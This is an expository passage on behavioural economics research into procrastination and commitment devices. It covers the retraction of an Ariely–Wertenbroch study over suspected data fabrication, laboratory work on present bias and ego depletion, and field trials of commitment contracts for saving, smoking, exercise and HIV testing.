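The experiment was large enough to detect differences of the size originally reported, but it could have missed a modest benefit. Hyndman and Bisin had also run a version in 2024 with 120 people, assigning whole sessions rather than individuals to each condition, with much the same results. The changes in payment and format are unlikely to explain the failure, because they applied equally to all three groups.

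### The data files and the retraction

Hyndman had become interested in the study as a graduate student. In 2006 he asked for the data and received three spreadsheets from Ariely's MIT email address. In 2023 he passed them to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write Data Colada, a blog that investigates problems in published research. They published their analysis of the proofreading data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* on 31 August 2026.

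They argue that the effect was too large to believe. The averages of the weekly and single-deadline groups were 2.5 standard deviations apart, whereas the average heights of men and women are about 1.8 apart. They also found that 18 of the 20 students in the single-deadline group had a "twin", another student with the same score on all three texts. Each pair of twins had identification numbers ten apart, and the other two groups had no twins.

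Other patterns that one would expect were missing. Someone who is good at finding mistakes in one text should be good at finding them in another, and people who estimate how long a job took usually give round numbers. Simonsohn and colleagues compared the spreadsheet with the data from the replication:

| | Spreadsheet received in 2006 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between scores on different texts | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
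| Correlations between minutes spent on different texts | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Correlations between five ratings of the task | −0.29 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Time estimates that were round numbers | 11.7% | 85% |

They could think of no innocent explanation for all of this, and wrote that they believe someone "severely tampered with or fabricated" the data.

They made a similar allegation about the executive-education study two days later. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) reports that in the section with imposed deadlines, every final grade was a simple average of five components, with full marks for participation. In the other section, the same formula gave the recorded grade for 36 of 49 students. The other 13 recorded grades differed from the formula's result by whole numbers, such as 10 or 20 points, and 12 of these differences favoured the hypothesis that spreading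 out deadlines improves grades. With the recalculated grades, students who had spread out their own deadlines did significantly worse than students with imposed deadlines, so the reported 59% reduction disappears.

Simonsohn and colleagues also found a 2001 working paper that lacked the 59% result. One of its statistics matched the recalculated grades, while the published version of that statistic matched the grades in the spreadsheet. The journal reviews that Wertenbroch had kept show that a reviewer had asked for a comparison of this kind. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had altered the grades after the paper first went to the journal.

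Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering "convincing" and said that much or all of the data was false. He said he had run one early pilot study but had never had access to the data behind the published ones. He asked the journal for a retraction on 23 July, three days after Simonsohn and colleagues sent both authors drafts of their analyses.

Ariely had refused in 2024 when Hyndman and Bisin asked for permission to publish an analysis of the files, arguing among other things that the files might not contain the actual data. Simonsohn and colleagues reply that the files reproduce all the averages in the proofreading study's published results. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data. He said neither his records nor his memory was good enough to answer questions about them, and that he would cooperate with the journal. In a later video, quoted in Retraction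 Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, he said the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

The journal retracted the paper on 2 September, with the agreement of both authors. According to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, the retraction notice says that the journal can't confirm that the data are authentic and complete. The notice does not establish who, if anyone, altered them. The allegation of tampering or fabrication comes from Simonsohn and colleagues.

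### What remains of the case for deadlines

Without this paper, there is much less reason to think that people's own deadlines improve their work, or that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else improve it more. In the analysis of the course grades, the 13 changes cancelled out, so they do not explain the average difference between the two sections. But that difference is not reliable evidence while the rest of the file is in doubt. Even if the file were sound, the sections might have differed for other reasons, because the experiment assigned whole sections to each condition instead of individual students.

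Wertenbroch argues that whether people want precommitment is a separate question from whether it works. The replication supports the claim that people want it. About nine in ten of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the final date, and each deadline exposed them to a penalty of $2 a day if they missed it. However, they may have just wanted to spread out the work, or thought the experimenters expected them to set deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch had tried to rule out the first explanation with a pilot study in which students set an early deadline for a single paper, but that study was also in the retracted article.

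Deadlines seem to have done harm in two other experiments. Hyndman and Bisin describe an earlier study of their own, published in 2020, in which people had several tasks and earned money for each one they finished, but nothing for partial work. They could not submit a task after its deadline. People with deadlines finished fewer tasks than people without them. Bisin and Hyndman's explanation is that the people with deadlines put off each task until just before it was due, then found it harder than expected and ran out of time.

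In the other experiment, by Burger, Charness and Lynham in 2011, participants could earn $95 by spending 75 hours studying in a particular place over five weeks. Some also had to complete about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. About 40% of this group earned the money, compared with over 60% of those who could arrange the hours as they liked. This is the loss of flexibility that Laibson's model predicts. Someone who falls ill in the second week can make up the hours in the third only if there are no weekly deadlines.

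### Paying to be bound

Other laboratory experiments give better evidence that people know about their self-control problems and want help with them. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, had students divide tedious jobs, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose once in advance and again when the first date arrived. The second time, they gave themselves about 9% less work for that day than they had planned. Their choices about money hardly changed in this way, as O'Donoghue and Rabin would expect.

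Augenblick and colleagues then offered the students a way to make their advance choice more likely to count. When the offer was free, 59% accepted it, but few did when it cost 25 cents. Those who accepted had generally shown more present bias in their earlier choices, so they seem to have had some idea of their problem rather than accepting a free offer at random because they didn't care either way. They also seem to have valued the solution at very little, which may have been reasonable, since it would only have kept them from shifting a modest amount of transcription to a later week.

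People may also want to commit themselves to making an effort. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, Studer, Koch and colleagues (2019) gave people choices between easier tasks and harder ones with better rewards. Participants took on the harder tasks more often when they could commit themselves in advance. This resembles the pigeon experiments, except that the temptation was to avoid effort rather than to eat sooner.

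In Houser, Schunk and colleagues' *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory* (2018), people doing a dull counting task faced a repeated temptation to stop and browse the internet. Some chose to remove the temptation, even when this cost them something. They might have done so because they expected to give in or, like Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter, because they expected to resist and didn't want the strain.

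Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, found a way to separate the two reasons. Participants did a tedious task during which they might have the chance to read a story. Beforehand, she asked them to rank having no access to the story, having to read it, and having the choice. Between a quarter and a third gave the dieter's ranking: no access first, then the choice, then having to read it. Ranking the choice above having to read the story suggests that they expected to resist it.

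A random draw then gave some of these people the choice they had hoped to avoid, and virtually all of them resisted. Counting only the people who gave in would therefore underestimate how many benefit from removing a temptation. But not reading one story takes little effort, and the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to avoid a craving that returns every evening.

### Whether resistance runs out

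Resisting temptation might be tiring as well as unpleasant. In the 1990s, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy, so that using it for one purpose leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says the idea came from a year of reading other people's research. He noticed that sailors watching sonar screens lost concentration even when their lives depended on it, and that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

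In the most famous experiment, from 1998, students sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes instead. They all then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the cookie eaters after about 19. By 2010, researchers had run almost two hundred tests of the idea that using self-control depletes it, with an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 67 times in 100.

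That average came mostly from small published studies, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by having 23 laboratories follow one procedure and report their results whatever they were. With 2,141 participants, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Baumeister objected that the first task, in which people had to respond to some words containing the letter "e" but not others, was a poor way to tire self-control.

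His long-standing collaborator Kathleen Vohs then led another test, using procedures chosen with the help of experts on the theory. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, collected results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, so if a depleted person were compared with someone who wasn't depleted, the depleted person would do worse about 52 times in 100. Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) gave 1,775 people in 12 laboratories a more demanding first task and found a slightly larger effect of 0.10, which, unlike the earlier result, was statistically significant.

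Baumeister still regards ego depletion as well established. He says he has revised the theory several times, for example when it turned out that depleted people perform well if they have a good enough incentive, though they are more depleted afterwards. But if an incentive can restore someone's performance, they had not run out of anything they needed. They may just have become less willing to make an effort. The large replications don't rule out that some tasks cause some depletion, but they don't support an effect as large as psychologists used to report.

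These laboratory tasks are also a poor guide to giving up smoking. They last minutes, and the participants have no reason to care about them beyond wanting to be helpful. A task such as ignoring the letter "e" doesn't test a resolution that anyone has held for months. A smoker cares about the result, faces the same temptation many times and can learn from her lapses. A person could get through a hundred such tasks without tiring and still be worn down by a month of cravings.

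### Overrating one's own restraint

Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009), in *The Restraint Bias*, argue that people commonly overestimate their self-control, and that this mistake leads them into temptation. Someone who thinks she can resist any temptation has no reason to avoid it or to bind herself in advance. In one of their experiments, students entering or leaving a cafeteria chose a snack to take away. If they brought it back uneaten a week later, they could keep it and would also receive some money. Students who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than hungry students did, and were more likely to eat them within the week.

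The students in that experiment differed in how hungry they were when they chose. In another experiment, researchers changed smokers' confidence directly by giving them a sham test and telling some that they had a high capacity for self-control and others that they had a low one. The smokers then had to watch a film about smoking without lighting a cigarette, and could earn more by keeping the cigarette closer to hand. Those told that they had high self-control chose more temptation, and more of them smoked.

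The same researchers followed people who had recently quit smoking. Those who were most confident in their self-control exposed themselves to more temptation, and more of them had relapsed four months later. This is closer to ordinary life than a film and a sham test, but confident people may have differed from the others in ways that also made them more likely to relapse. All four studies in the paper were small.

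People are overconfident partly because they find it hard to imagine a craving when they are calm. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) asked smokers how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette during a second session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette when they made the prediction asked for less than they later wanted. Those who were already craving one predicted much more accurately.

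Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, found a similar lack of foresight about work. Participants chose to do less work when it was immediate than when it was some way off, with a β of about 0.83, but they showed almost no awareness of this when predicting their later choices. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment on Greek letters, in which a majority accepted a free commitment. People may know in general that they put things off without expecting to do it on any particular day.

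This makes it difficult to choose when to offer someone a restriction. A smoker who is calm on Sunday endorses quitting and is willing to hand over a deposit. But she is also likely to underestimate Wednesday's craving and choose a deposit too small to stop her from smoking.

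## Field trials of commitment contracts and their effects

A smoker who chooses too small a deposit while calm will probably lose it, but other smokers will choose a larger one or have milder cravings. To measure the overall effect of these contracts, researchers offer them to randomly chosen people and later compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

Four field trials of commitment contracts deal with saving, smoking, exercise and medical testing. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered clients of a rural bank in the Philippines a savings account that stayed locked until a date or balance they chose. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the same country an account to pay into for six months. The smokers then took a urine test, and their money went to charity if they failed. Royer, Stehr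 and Sydnor (2015), in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, paid workers at a Fortune 500 company to use its gym, then let some of them stake their own money on continuing. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, offered men in Malawi an appointment for an HIV test, a deposit they would lose if they didn't come, or both.

### Everyone offered and those who accept

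Derksen and colleagues recruited 1,232 men in the bars and nightclubs of Zomba, a city where about 13% of people have HIV and where testing and treatment are free. Of these men, 87% said they would take a test on the spot, but 73% had not had one in the past three months. Every man received some phone credit and a voucher for a little more, redeemable at any of 11 clinics. Men offered an appointment could also choose a clinic, date and time, with no penalty for not attending. Staff phoned them two days beforehand.

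Among men who got neither offer, 11% had a test during the three months of the study. The rate was 16 percentage points higher among men offered only an appointment, including the third who declined it. If the offer made no difference to those who declined, all 16 extra tests per 100 men came from the 66 or so who signed up, so the appointment raised their testing rate by 16/66, or about 24 percentage points.

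People who want to be bound may behave differently even without a commitment contract. The researchers asked all the men whether they wanted to put down a deposit, including those who would never get the chance. Among men who had neither a deposit nor an appointment, about 15% of those who had wanted a deposit went for a test, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Comparing the men who accepted a deposit with the men who refused would have wrongly attributed this difference to the deposit.

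A health ministry deciding whether to offer commitment contracts needs to know the effect on everyone who is offered one. The effect on those who accept is a better measure of what the contract does, but only for the kind of person who signs one. Ashraf and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effects of a compulsory pension scheme.

| Offer | Take-up | Effect on everyone offered | Effect on those who accepted |
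|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | 411 pesos more in the bank after a year | about 1,700 pesos |
| Deposit lost by smoking | 11% | 3 points more passed a test at six months | about 27 points |
| Deposit lost by skipping the gym | 12% | 17% more went weekly than with the incentive alone | – |
| Appointment for an HIV test | 65% | 16 points more had a test | 24 points |
| Deposit lost by not visiting a clinic | 49% | 8 points more had a test | 11 to 13 points |

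The two figures marked "about" are the effect on everyone offered divided by the share who accepted. For savings, the share is 24% of the 842 clients who were due to get the offer, though only 710 got it. This method can mislead when groups differ by chance. It would give 16 or 17 points for the deposits in Malawi, but the figure of 11 to 13 is more direct because it comes from comparing men who wanted a deposit and got one with men who wanted one and didn't.

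### Appointments against deposits

The deposit in Malawi was 1,000 kwacha (about $1.38), or half a typical day's income. It came out of the 2,000 kwacha of phone credit the men were due for taking part, and Derksen and colleagues expect that fewer would have signed up if they had been asked for cash. Even so, the deposit, a hard commitment, raised testing by only half as much as an appointment, a soft one. Offering men both raised testing by 18 points, compared with 16 for the appointment alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

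Appointments raised testing by about 20 percentage points among men who had wanted a deposit, a stricter commitment, but didn't get one, compared with 9 points among men who hadn't wanted a deposit. If wanting a deposit is a sign that a man knows he puts things off, appointments seem to help with the same problem that deposits are meant to solve.

The deposit did poorly partly because men got their money back for visiting a clinic, whether or not they had the test. In the group offered only deposits, 9% visited a clinic and left without a test, compared with 5% of the men offered nothing. If we count visits instead of tests, the deposit's effect is larger and no longer statistically distinguishable from the appointment's. A deposit refunded only after a test might have done better, though it might also have put more men off.

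An appointment also sets a date, brings a reminder, and means that somebody is expecting you. The reminder clearly mattered. Men without appointments had almost stopped coming for tests about two weeks after joining the study, while men with appointments kept coming for much longer, including many who had missed the agreed day. But among men who were offered only an appointment and had a test after the reminder call, 71% came on the appointment date, two days after the call. A reminder alone would have spread the visits out more. Shorter queues can't explain the effect, since these clinics seldom had queues.

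Commitment devices don't help people who don't want the thing they are committing to. Derksen and colleagues cite a trial in which appointments did not increase Covid vaccination among people hesitant about the vaccine. Most of the men in Zomba, however, had said they were willing to take a test, and a third gave being too busy, lazy or forgetful as a reason for avoiding one, so an appointment could help them do something they already endorsed.

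### Locking up savings

The Philippine account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it added only the restriction on withdrawals. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they brought documents to prove it, but nobody withdrew early for these reasons in the first six months.

After a year, clients assigned to the offer had on average 411 pesos (about $8) more in the bank than clients in the control group, counting their ordinary accounts as well. This was about 80% of their average starting balance of roughly 500 pesos. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70 pesos less than the control group to 890 pesos more, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

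The visit from the bank's marketers might also have encouraged people to save. To check this, Ashraf and colleagues had the marketers visit a third group with the same script, up to and including a certificate with the client's savings goal written on it, but without offering the account. This group saved 124 pesos more than the control group. The group offered the account saved another 288 pesos on top of that, but this difference could be due to chance. The share of clients who saved more is firmer evidence, because a few large balances can't distort it. Clients offered the account were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have increased their savings, and about 6 points more likely than clients who only received the visit. Both differences were statistically significant.

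Few of the clients who opened an account made much use of it. A year later, half of the 202 accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The contract prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and only two clients chose automatic transfers. As with the Malawi deposit, clients kept to what they had bound themselves to do, but many never took the next step that the contract was meant to encourage.

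Clients who had set a target balance had a reason to go on paying in, because otherwise they couldn't get at what was already there. After a year, only 6 of these 62 clients had reached their target. The others weren't necessarily failing, since some may have chosen a distant target, but their money was stuck. (A determined client could have borrowed the difference from a friend for five minutes, though there is no sign that anybody did.)

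### After the contract ends

A contract that works only while it is in force may still be worth having. Someone saving for a roof must not withdraw her savings until she can pay the roofer, but after that she no longer needs the contract. But a smoker who quits for six months and then goes back to a pack a day has gained much less, so what people do after the contract ends matters a great deal for smoking and exercise.

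The best evidence comes from the smokers. Those offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months, when their money depended on it. Giné and colleagues tested people again at twelve months, without warning and with no money at stake, and the effect was still there. The lack of warning is important because a smoker who knows the date of a test can try to stop just in time for it.

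According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, deposit collectors visited some of the smokers frequently, and nobody knows how much of the contract's effect came from these visits and how much from the money. In the same trial, the researchers gave other smokers cue cards to help them manage cravings, but the cards had no effect. Over 99% of these smokers accepted the cards, but a year later fewer than half remembered them and knew where they were, and only about 5% said they still used them.

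Workers in the gym trial responded strongly while they were paid to go, but the incentive alone had a modest effect at best once the payments stopped. Among workers who could also sign a commitment contract, attendance was still higher a year after the incentive ended. Only 12% of them signed, so either those few changed their habits a great deal or the offer also encouraged some who turned it down. About 27% of signers lost their money, a low rate for such contracts. The signers had just been paid to go to the gym for some time, so they may have known better than most people what they could keep up.

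Lasting effects are slightly surprising on Bénabou and Tirole's account of willpower, in which a person learns nothing about her own willpower from a success that someone else enforced. But a deposit leaves her free to fail, so she may learn something about it when she succeeds. Six months without cigarettes may also weaken the craving, and going to the gym often enough may make it a habit. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

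The other two trials provide little evidence about persistence. After a year, 110 of the savings accounts with a fixed date had matured, and in 109 of them the client left the money in and renewed the restriction. This shows that people were willing to be bound again, but not what they would do without the restriction. In Malawi, the researchers lost touch with too many of the men to learn anything from a later survey. A single test doesn't have to become a habit, though, and the appointments don't seem to have just brought forward tests that the men would have had anyway. If they had, men in the control group should have kept coming in for tests later in the study, and almost none did.

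### Other trials of health commitments

Derksen and colleagues also collected results from earlier trials of commitments in health. In trials that offered people the chance to stake money, an average of 26% accepted, 65% of those who accepted lost their stake, and the target behaviour became 38% more common than in the comparison group. Individual effects ranged from 3% to 91%. These percentages depend heavily on how common the behaviour was to begin with. Deposits in Malawi raised testing by 8 percentage points, which is a 73% increase because only 11% of men got tested without any offer.

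Deposit contracts consistently increase the number of smokers who quit, even though most who sign them fail. In an American trial by Halpern and colleagues, only 13% to 15% of smokers accepted a contract, and 84% to 89% of those who did lost money, but quitting still rose by 57% to 85%. So few smokers quit in a given period that even a few more successes can noticeably raise the total.

The results for exercise suggest that longer or more pleasant contracts may help. Bhattacharya and colleagues nudged people towards contracts of different lengths. About the same share signed in each group, but those nudged towards 20 weeks completed 28% more weeks of exercise than those nudged towards 8, while those nudged towards 12 completed only 6% more. Milkman and colleagues kept tempting audiobooks at the gym so that people could listen to them only there. Attendance rose by 33%, although participants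 had no money at stake, and 61% of them were willing to pay something for this arrangement.

A popular commitment can still have a small effect. Sadoff and colleagues offered food shoppers in Los Angeles the chance to commit to food choices they had made earlier. 78% accepted and none of them lost money, but purchases of fruit and vegetables rose by only 6%.

It is hard to say whether hard commitments work better than soft ones, because the two have mostly been tried on different problems. The Malawi trial is valuable because it compared them on the same men, and the soft commitment worked better. But going to a clinic once is fairly easy for someone who means to go and keeps putting it off, while giving up smoking means refusing cigarettes for months. A phone call two days before the quit date seems unlikely to be enough for that.

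A client who opened a locked savings account and never paid in again only lost access to her 100 pesos for a while, whereas a smoker who failed the urine test lost everything she had deposited. Savings contracts can also carry penalties. In a trial reported in *When Commitment Fails* (John 2020), clients chose a penalty for missing instalments, and 55% of them ended up paying it, although average savings rose substantially.

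### Whether people are better off

A trial can show that a commitment contract led more people to quit, save or take a test. To conclude that the contract made them better off, we also need to know what the change was worth to them and what they gave up for it. Average effects don't show what people gave up, because the people who gain from a contract are often not the same people who lose from it.

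If 100 smokers in the Philippines are offered a commitment contract, about 11 sign. Of those, 7 fail and lose their deposits, and 4 pass. Roughly 3 of the 100 quit because of the offer. Quitting is worth so much that the total gain probably exceeds the total loss, but the 7 who failed don't share in it. By the same calculation, about 31 men in Malawi lost their deposits for every 8 extra tests.

Derksen and colleagues say that the men who lost their stakes were made worse off. They did end up worse off, but signing could still have been a reasonable bet. A man who put down $1.38 had a 64% chance of losing it, so the deposit cost him 88 cents on average, and it raised his chance of having a test by about 11 percentage points. That works out to about $8 for each extra test, or roughly three days' income, before counting the trip and the worry. This is extremely cheap for a man who turns out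 to have HIV and gets treatment, but it may be too much for a man at low risk who had a test last year. The trial can't show how many of the men were in each position.

A larger bank balance also doesn't always mean that a client is better off. Nearly half of the clients with locked accounts were saving for Christmas, a birthday or some other celebration. Families there often borrow from moneylenders at high interest to pay for the annual fiesta, so saving for it could benefit them. But a client's balance would look the same if she met her target by spending less on food or by depositing cash she already kept at home.

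Trials can also miss benefits. If Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter signed a contract to spare herself the strain of resisting cake, her behaviour wouldn't change, so a trial would show no effect on her.

People's choices after trying a contract are some evidence of whether it suited them. The savings clients who renewed their accounts knew what it was like to be locked out of their money, and those with the largest balances gave up a higher interest rate to stay. But some clients may have stayed only because they hadn't got round to moving the money. We would also expect clients whose accounts had matured to be the most satisfied, and a client with 100 pesos locked in and a distant target was not asked whether she would do it again.

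Karlan, who worked on both Philippine trials, was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board. They disclosed these ties in the smoking paper. The random assignment and urine tests leave less room for bias than a survey of satisfied customers would, but the ties are still a reason to want more trials by people with no stake in the results.

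## Field evidence on who chooses commitment and who chooses it badly

Most of the smokers who signed a contract in the Philippines lost their deposits. Fewer would lose them if most signers were people a contract could help. The formal models give some reason to expect that most are, since people who foresee no lapses have no reason to sign. But people may also sign because they misjudge the contract or want to please whoever is offering it. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to measure how well people foresee their lapses without relying on whether they signed.

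### Desired, expected and actual gym visits

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in a large city in the American Midwest. In an online session, members forecast how many days they would go over the next four weeks, both without payment and for payments of $1 to $12 a visit. They also said how much guaranteed money they would give up for each per-visit payment offer. The researchers then drew one question at random and carried out the member's answer, so a careless answer could cost the member money. The gym's entry records showed how often each member went.

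Without payment, members expected to go 11.5 times and went 7.2 times. When paid $7 a visit, they expected to go 17.7 times and went 13.3 times. They predicted almost exactly how many visits the money would add, about six, but overestimated how often they would go without it.

Carrera and colleagues inferred whether members wanted a push to exercise from how much money they would give up to be paid for each visit. Suppose a woman with no self-control problem expects to make 13 visits. A payment of $1 a visit is worth about $13 to her. It might lead her to make a fourteenth visit, but if a dollar can change her mind, she was nearly indifferent about going, so the extra visit adds almost nothing to the payment's value. A member who also expects to make 13 visits but would give up $18 for the payment must want the extra push. Members valued this payment at $18.30 on average, though they expected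 to earn only $12.92 from it. Some may just have liked any offer to do with exercise, so Carrera and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate, using only increases in the payment beyond the first dollar. By that estimate, members would give up $1.78 to get themselves to make one more visit.

Members therefore knew that they had a problem but underestimated it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their average β was 0.55 and that they believed it was 0.84. They also list estimates from other studies that measured both numbers:

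| What people were deciding about | Actual β | Believed β | Share of present bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the gym | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Insecticide-treated mosquito nets | 0.31 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Care for high blood pressure in India | 0.37 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Giving up smoking | 0.67 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Payday loans | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |

The last column divides people's believed present bias (1 minus the believed β) by their actual present bias (1 minus the actual β). The studies used different methods, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but partial naivety seems to be common. Augenblick and Rabin's laboratory participants foresaw almost none of their present bias. Partially naive people are the ones who may sign a contract that is too weak to help them.

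### Signing up to go more and to go less

Each member also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she went to the gym on at least 12 days. The second offer can't pay more than the first, so researchers usually infer that anyone who takes it wants help keeping to a plan. Of the members, 49% took it, compared with 64% when the target was 8 days and 32% when it was 16.

Carrera and colleagues then offered the opposite contracts, which paid the $80 only if the member went on fewer than 8, 12 or 16 days. Between 27% and 34% of members accepted these. A few people may have good reasons to exercise less, but it makes no sense to commit to going on at least 12 days and also on fewer than 12. Of the members who chose the contract for at least 12 days, 43% also chose the one for fewer than 12. Members who signed up to go less were also more likely than others to sign up to go more, the opposite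 of what we would expect if the contracts reflected their aims.

Carrera and colleagues' explanation is noisy valuation. To value a contract, a member has to guess how often she will go, how much the $80 will change that and how likely she is to miss the target. People make errors in both directions, but the errors don't cancel out if few people would want the contract after careful thought. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and one choice in ten is a mistake. Then 14% will sign, and about two-thirds of those who sign won't want the contract. Some people may also say yes to most offers, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something useless. Being observed may matter too, judging by the title of Exley and Naecker (2017), *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*.

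Carrera and colleagues checked several of the more innocent explanations. Members don't seem to have confused the two contracts, because those who expected to go often thought they would probably meet a target for going more and miss a target for going less. Excluding people who failed tests of attention or comprehension barely changed the results. The contracts for going less also weren't popular only with people who hardly went anyway, since members who expected to exceed the limit by four visits were nearly as likely to sign.

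Signing also had little to do with self-knowledge. Members who put a higher value on changing their own behaviour, or who overestimated their attendance by more, were only slightly more likely to sign up to go more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure of how much each member wants to change is noisy. A third of the individual estimates imply that the member would pay to go less.

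An experiment within the study gives better evidence. In the first wave, Carrera and colleagues showed some members a graph of their past visits, which had no effect on their forecasts. In later waves, they also asked the members who saw the graph to estimate their weekly average from it, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Forecasts fell, and the average believed β was 0.78, versus 0.86 among members given no information. The informed members valued the payments for visits more highly, as expected of people more aware of a self-control problem. But they were 8 percentage points less likely to sign up to go more, probably because they were less confident of reaching the target. Knowing themselves better can therefore lead people to turn down a penalty, as the formal models predict.

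### What signing cost

In the last wave, Carrera and colleagues promised some members $80 for making 12 visits and nothing for making fewer, whether or not they had chosen the contract. This added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who hadn't, so it didn't work noticeably better for those who had wanted it. Of the members who had wanted the contract, 35% missed the target.

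A member who signs the contract and misses the target loses $80 that they could have had for certain. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average signer ended up worse off by $7.91 with a target of 8 visits, $18.69 with 12 and $10.51 with 16. In their model, about a quarter of those who sign for 12 visits fall short, so the average signer forfeits about $21. The extra visits are worth only about $2.50 more to signers than the effort of making them.

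The extra visits are worth so little partly because members put them off. The contract had more effect towards the end of the four weeks, when members presumably had to go even on inconvenient days. A payment of $1.90 per visit gives everyone the same small incentive every day. According to the model, this payment would add as many visits across the whole membership as the contract, with a net benefit of $4.39 per member instead of $1.21, if we treat the money itself as a transfer.

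Carrera and colleagues do not claim that every commitment contract does harm. They studied one gym and one type of contract, and they judged welfare as if β were 1, which not everyone accepts. They also suggest that people may choose more carefully when more is at stake. The members were well educated, and over 95% answered two arithmetic questions correctly, so poor numeracy is unlikely to explain their choices. But the $80 came from the researchers. Across the penalty contracts that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, average take-up was 47% when researchers supplied the money and 22% when people staked their own.

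### Penalties too small to work

In John's trial, bank staff in the southern Philippines helped people plan for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and offered half of them an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two. A client who fell three deposits behind forfeited some of her own money to charity. She chose the amount when she opened the account, with a minimum of 150 pesos, or 250 for a larger goal, which was roughly a day's wage. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. Among these clients, 80% chose the minimum penalty and 55% defaulted.

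Like the partially naive gym-goer, these clients may have chosen penalties too low to work and lost the money without any benefit. John's model adds the risk of an emergency. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos a month and wants to buy something next month that costs 1,500 and is worth 2,200 to her, so she has to save 500 now. Each month there is a one in ten chance that an emergency will wipe out her income, in which case she can't buy it. Given that risk, saving the 500 will be worth 1,130 to her next month. If her β is 0.3, she values this at 339 when she decides whether to save, so she will spend the 500 unless the penalty is at least 161. But if she thinks her β is 0.4, she expects to value it at 452 and agrees to a penalty of 48, thinking that will be enough. When the time comes, she spends the 500 and pays the 48.

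A woman who knows that she needs a very large penalty may not sign a commitment contract, because she would also have to pay the penalty if an emergency came up. According to the model, the people most likely to sign are those who see that they have a problem but think a small penalty will solve it.

The timing of the defaults suggests that bad luck doesn't explain them. If emergencies had caused the defaults, about the same share of the remaining clients should have dropped out each week. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a second deposit, and only 10 defaulted after making more than five. John's survey found about 0.028 emergencies per person per week. If every emergency caused a default, 29% of clients would default over twelve weeks.

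It is less clear that larger penalties would have led these clients to save, because the bank could take only what was in the account. A client who had named a penalty of 1,000 pesos but deposited only 150 would have lost just 150 by stopping. In the first weeks, when most of the defaults happened, the bank could not have collected most of a large penalty unless the client had deposited more at the start.

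John also tried to measure self-knowledge before making the offer. She identified present bias from choices between money now and money later. She then asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among present-biased people, those who reported strong temptation were less likely to open the account, and less likely to open it and default, than those who reported little. John later reported that people with more self-knowledge also chose larger penalties, though this link was not statistically significant in her 2016 draft.

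These results fit the model, but they rest on 114 accounts and a questionable measure. People who reported more temptation were no more likely to be present-biased, which is odd if the voucher question measures how aware they are of their present bias.

### Workers and drinkers who chose repeatedly

People who need commitment do sometimes want it. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) describes a year-long experiment with full-time data-entry workers in India. The firm paid 0.03 rupees per correctly entered field, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. Under the commitment contract, workers earned half that rate if they missed a target and only the usual rate if they reached it. When they had the choice, workers set a target 36% of the time. Kaur and colleagues found that this raised output as much as an 18% increase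 in the piece rate would have.

Kaur and colleagues measured present bias by how workers' effort changed before payday. They randomly assigned workers to different paydays and found that people worked harder as payday approached. A worker who speeds up sharply just before payday is giving extra weight to money she will get soon. Output under the contract rose most among the workers who sped up most before payday, and this relationship grew stronger with experience.

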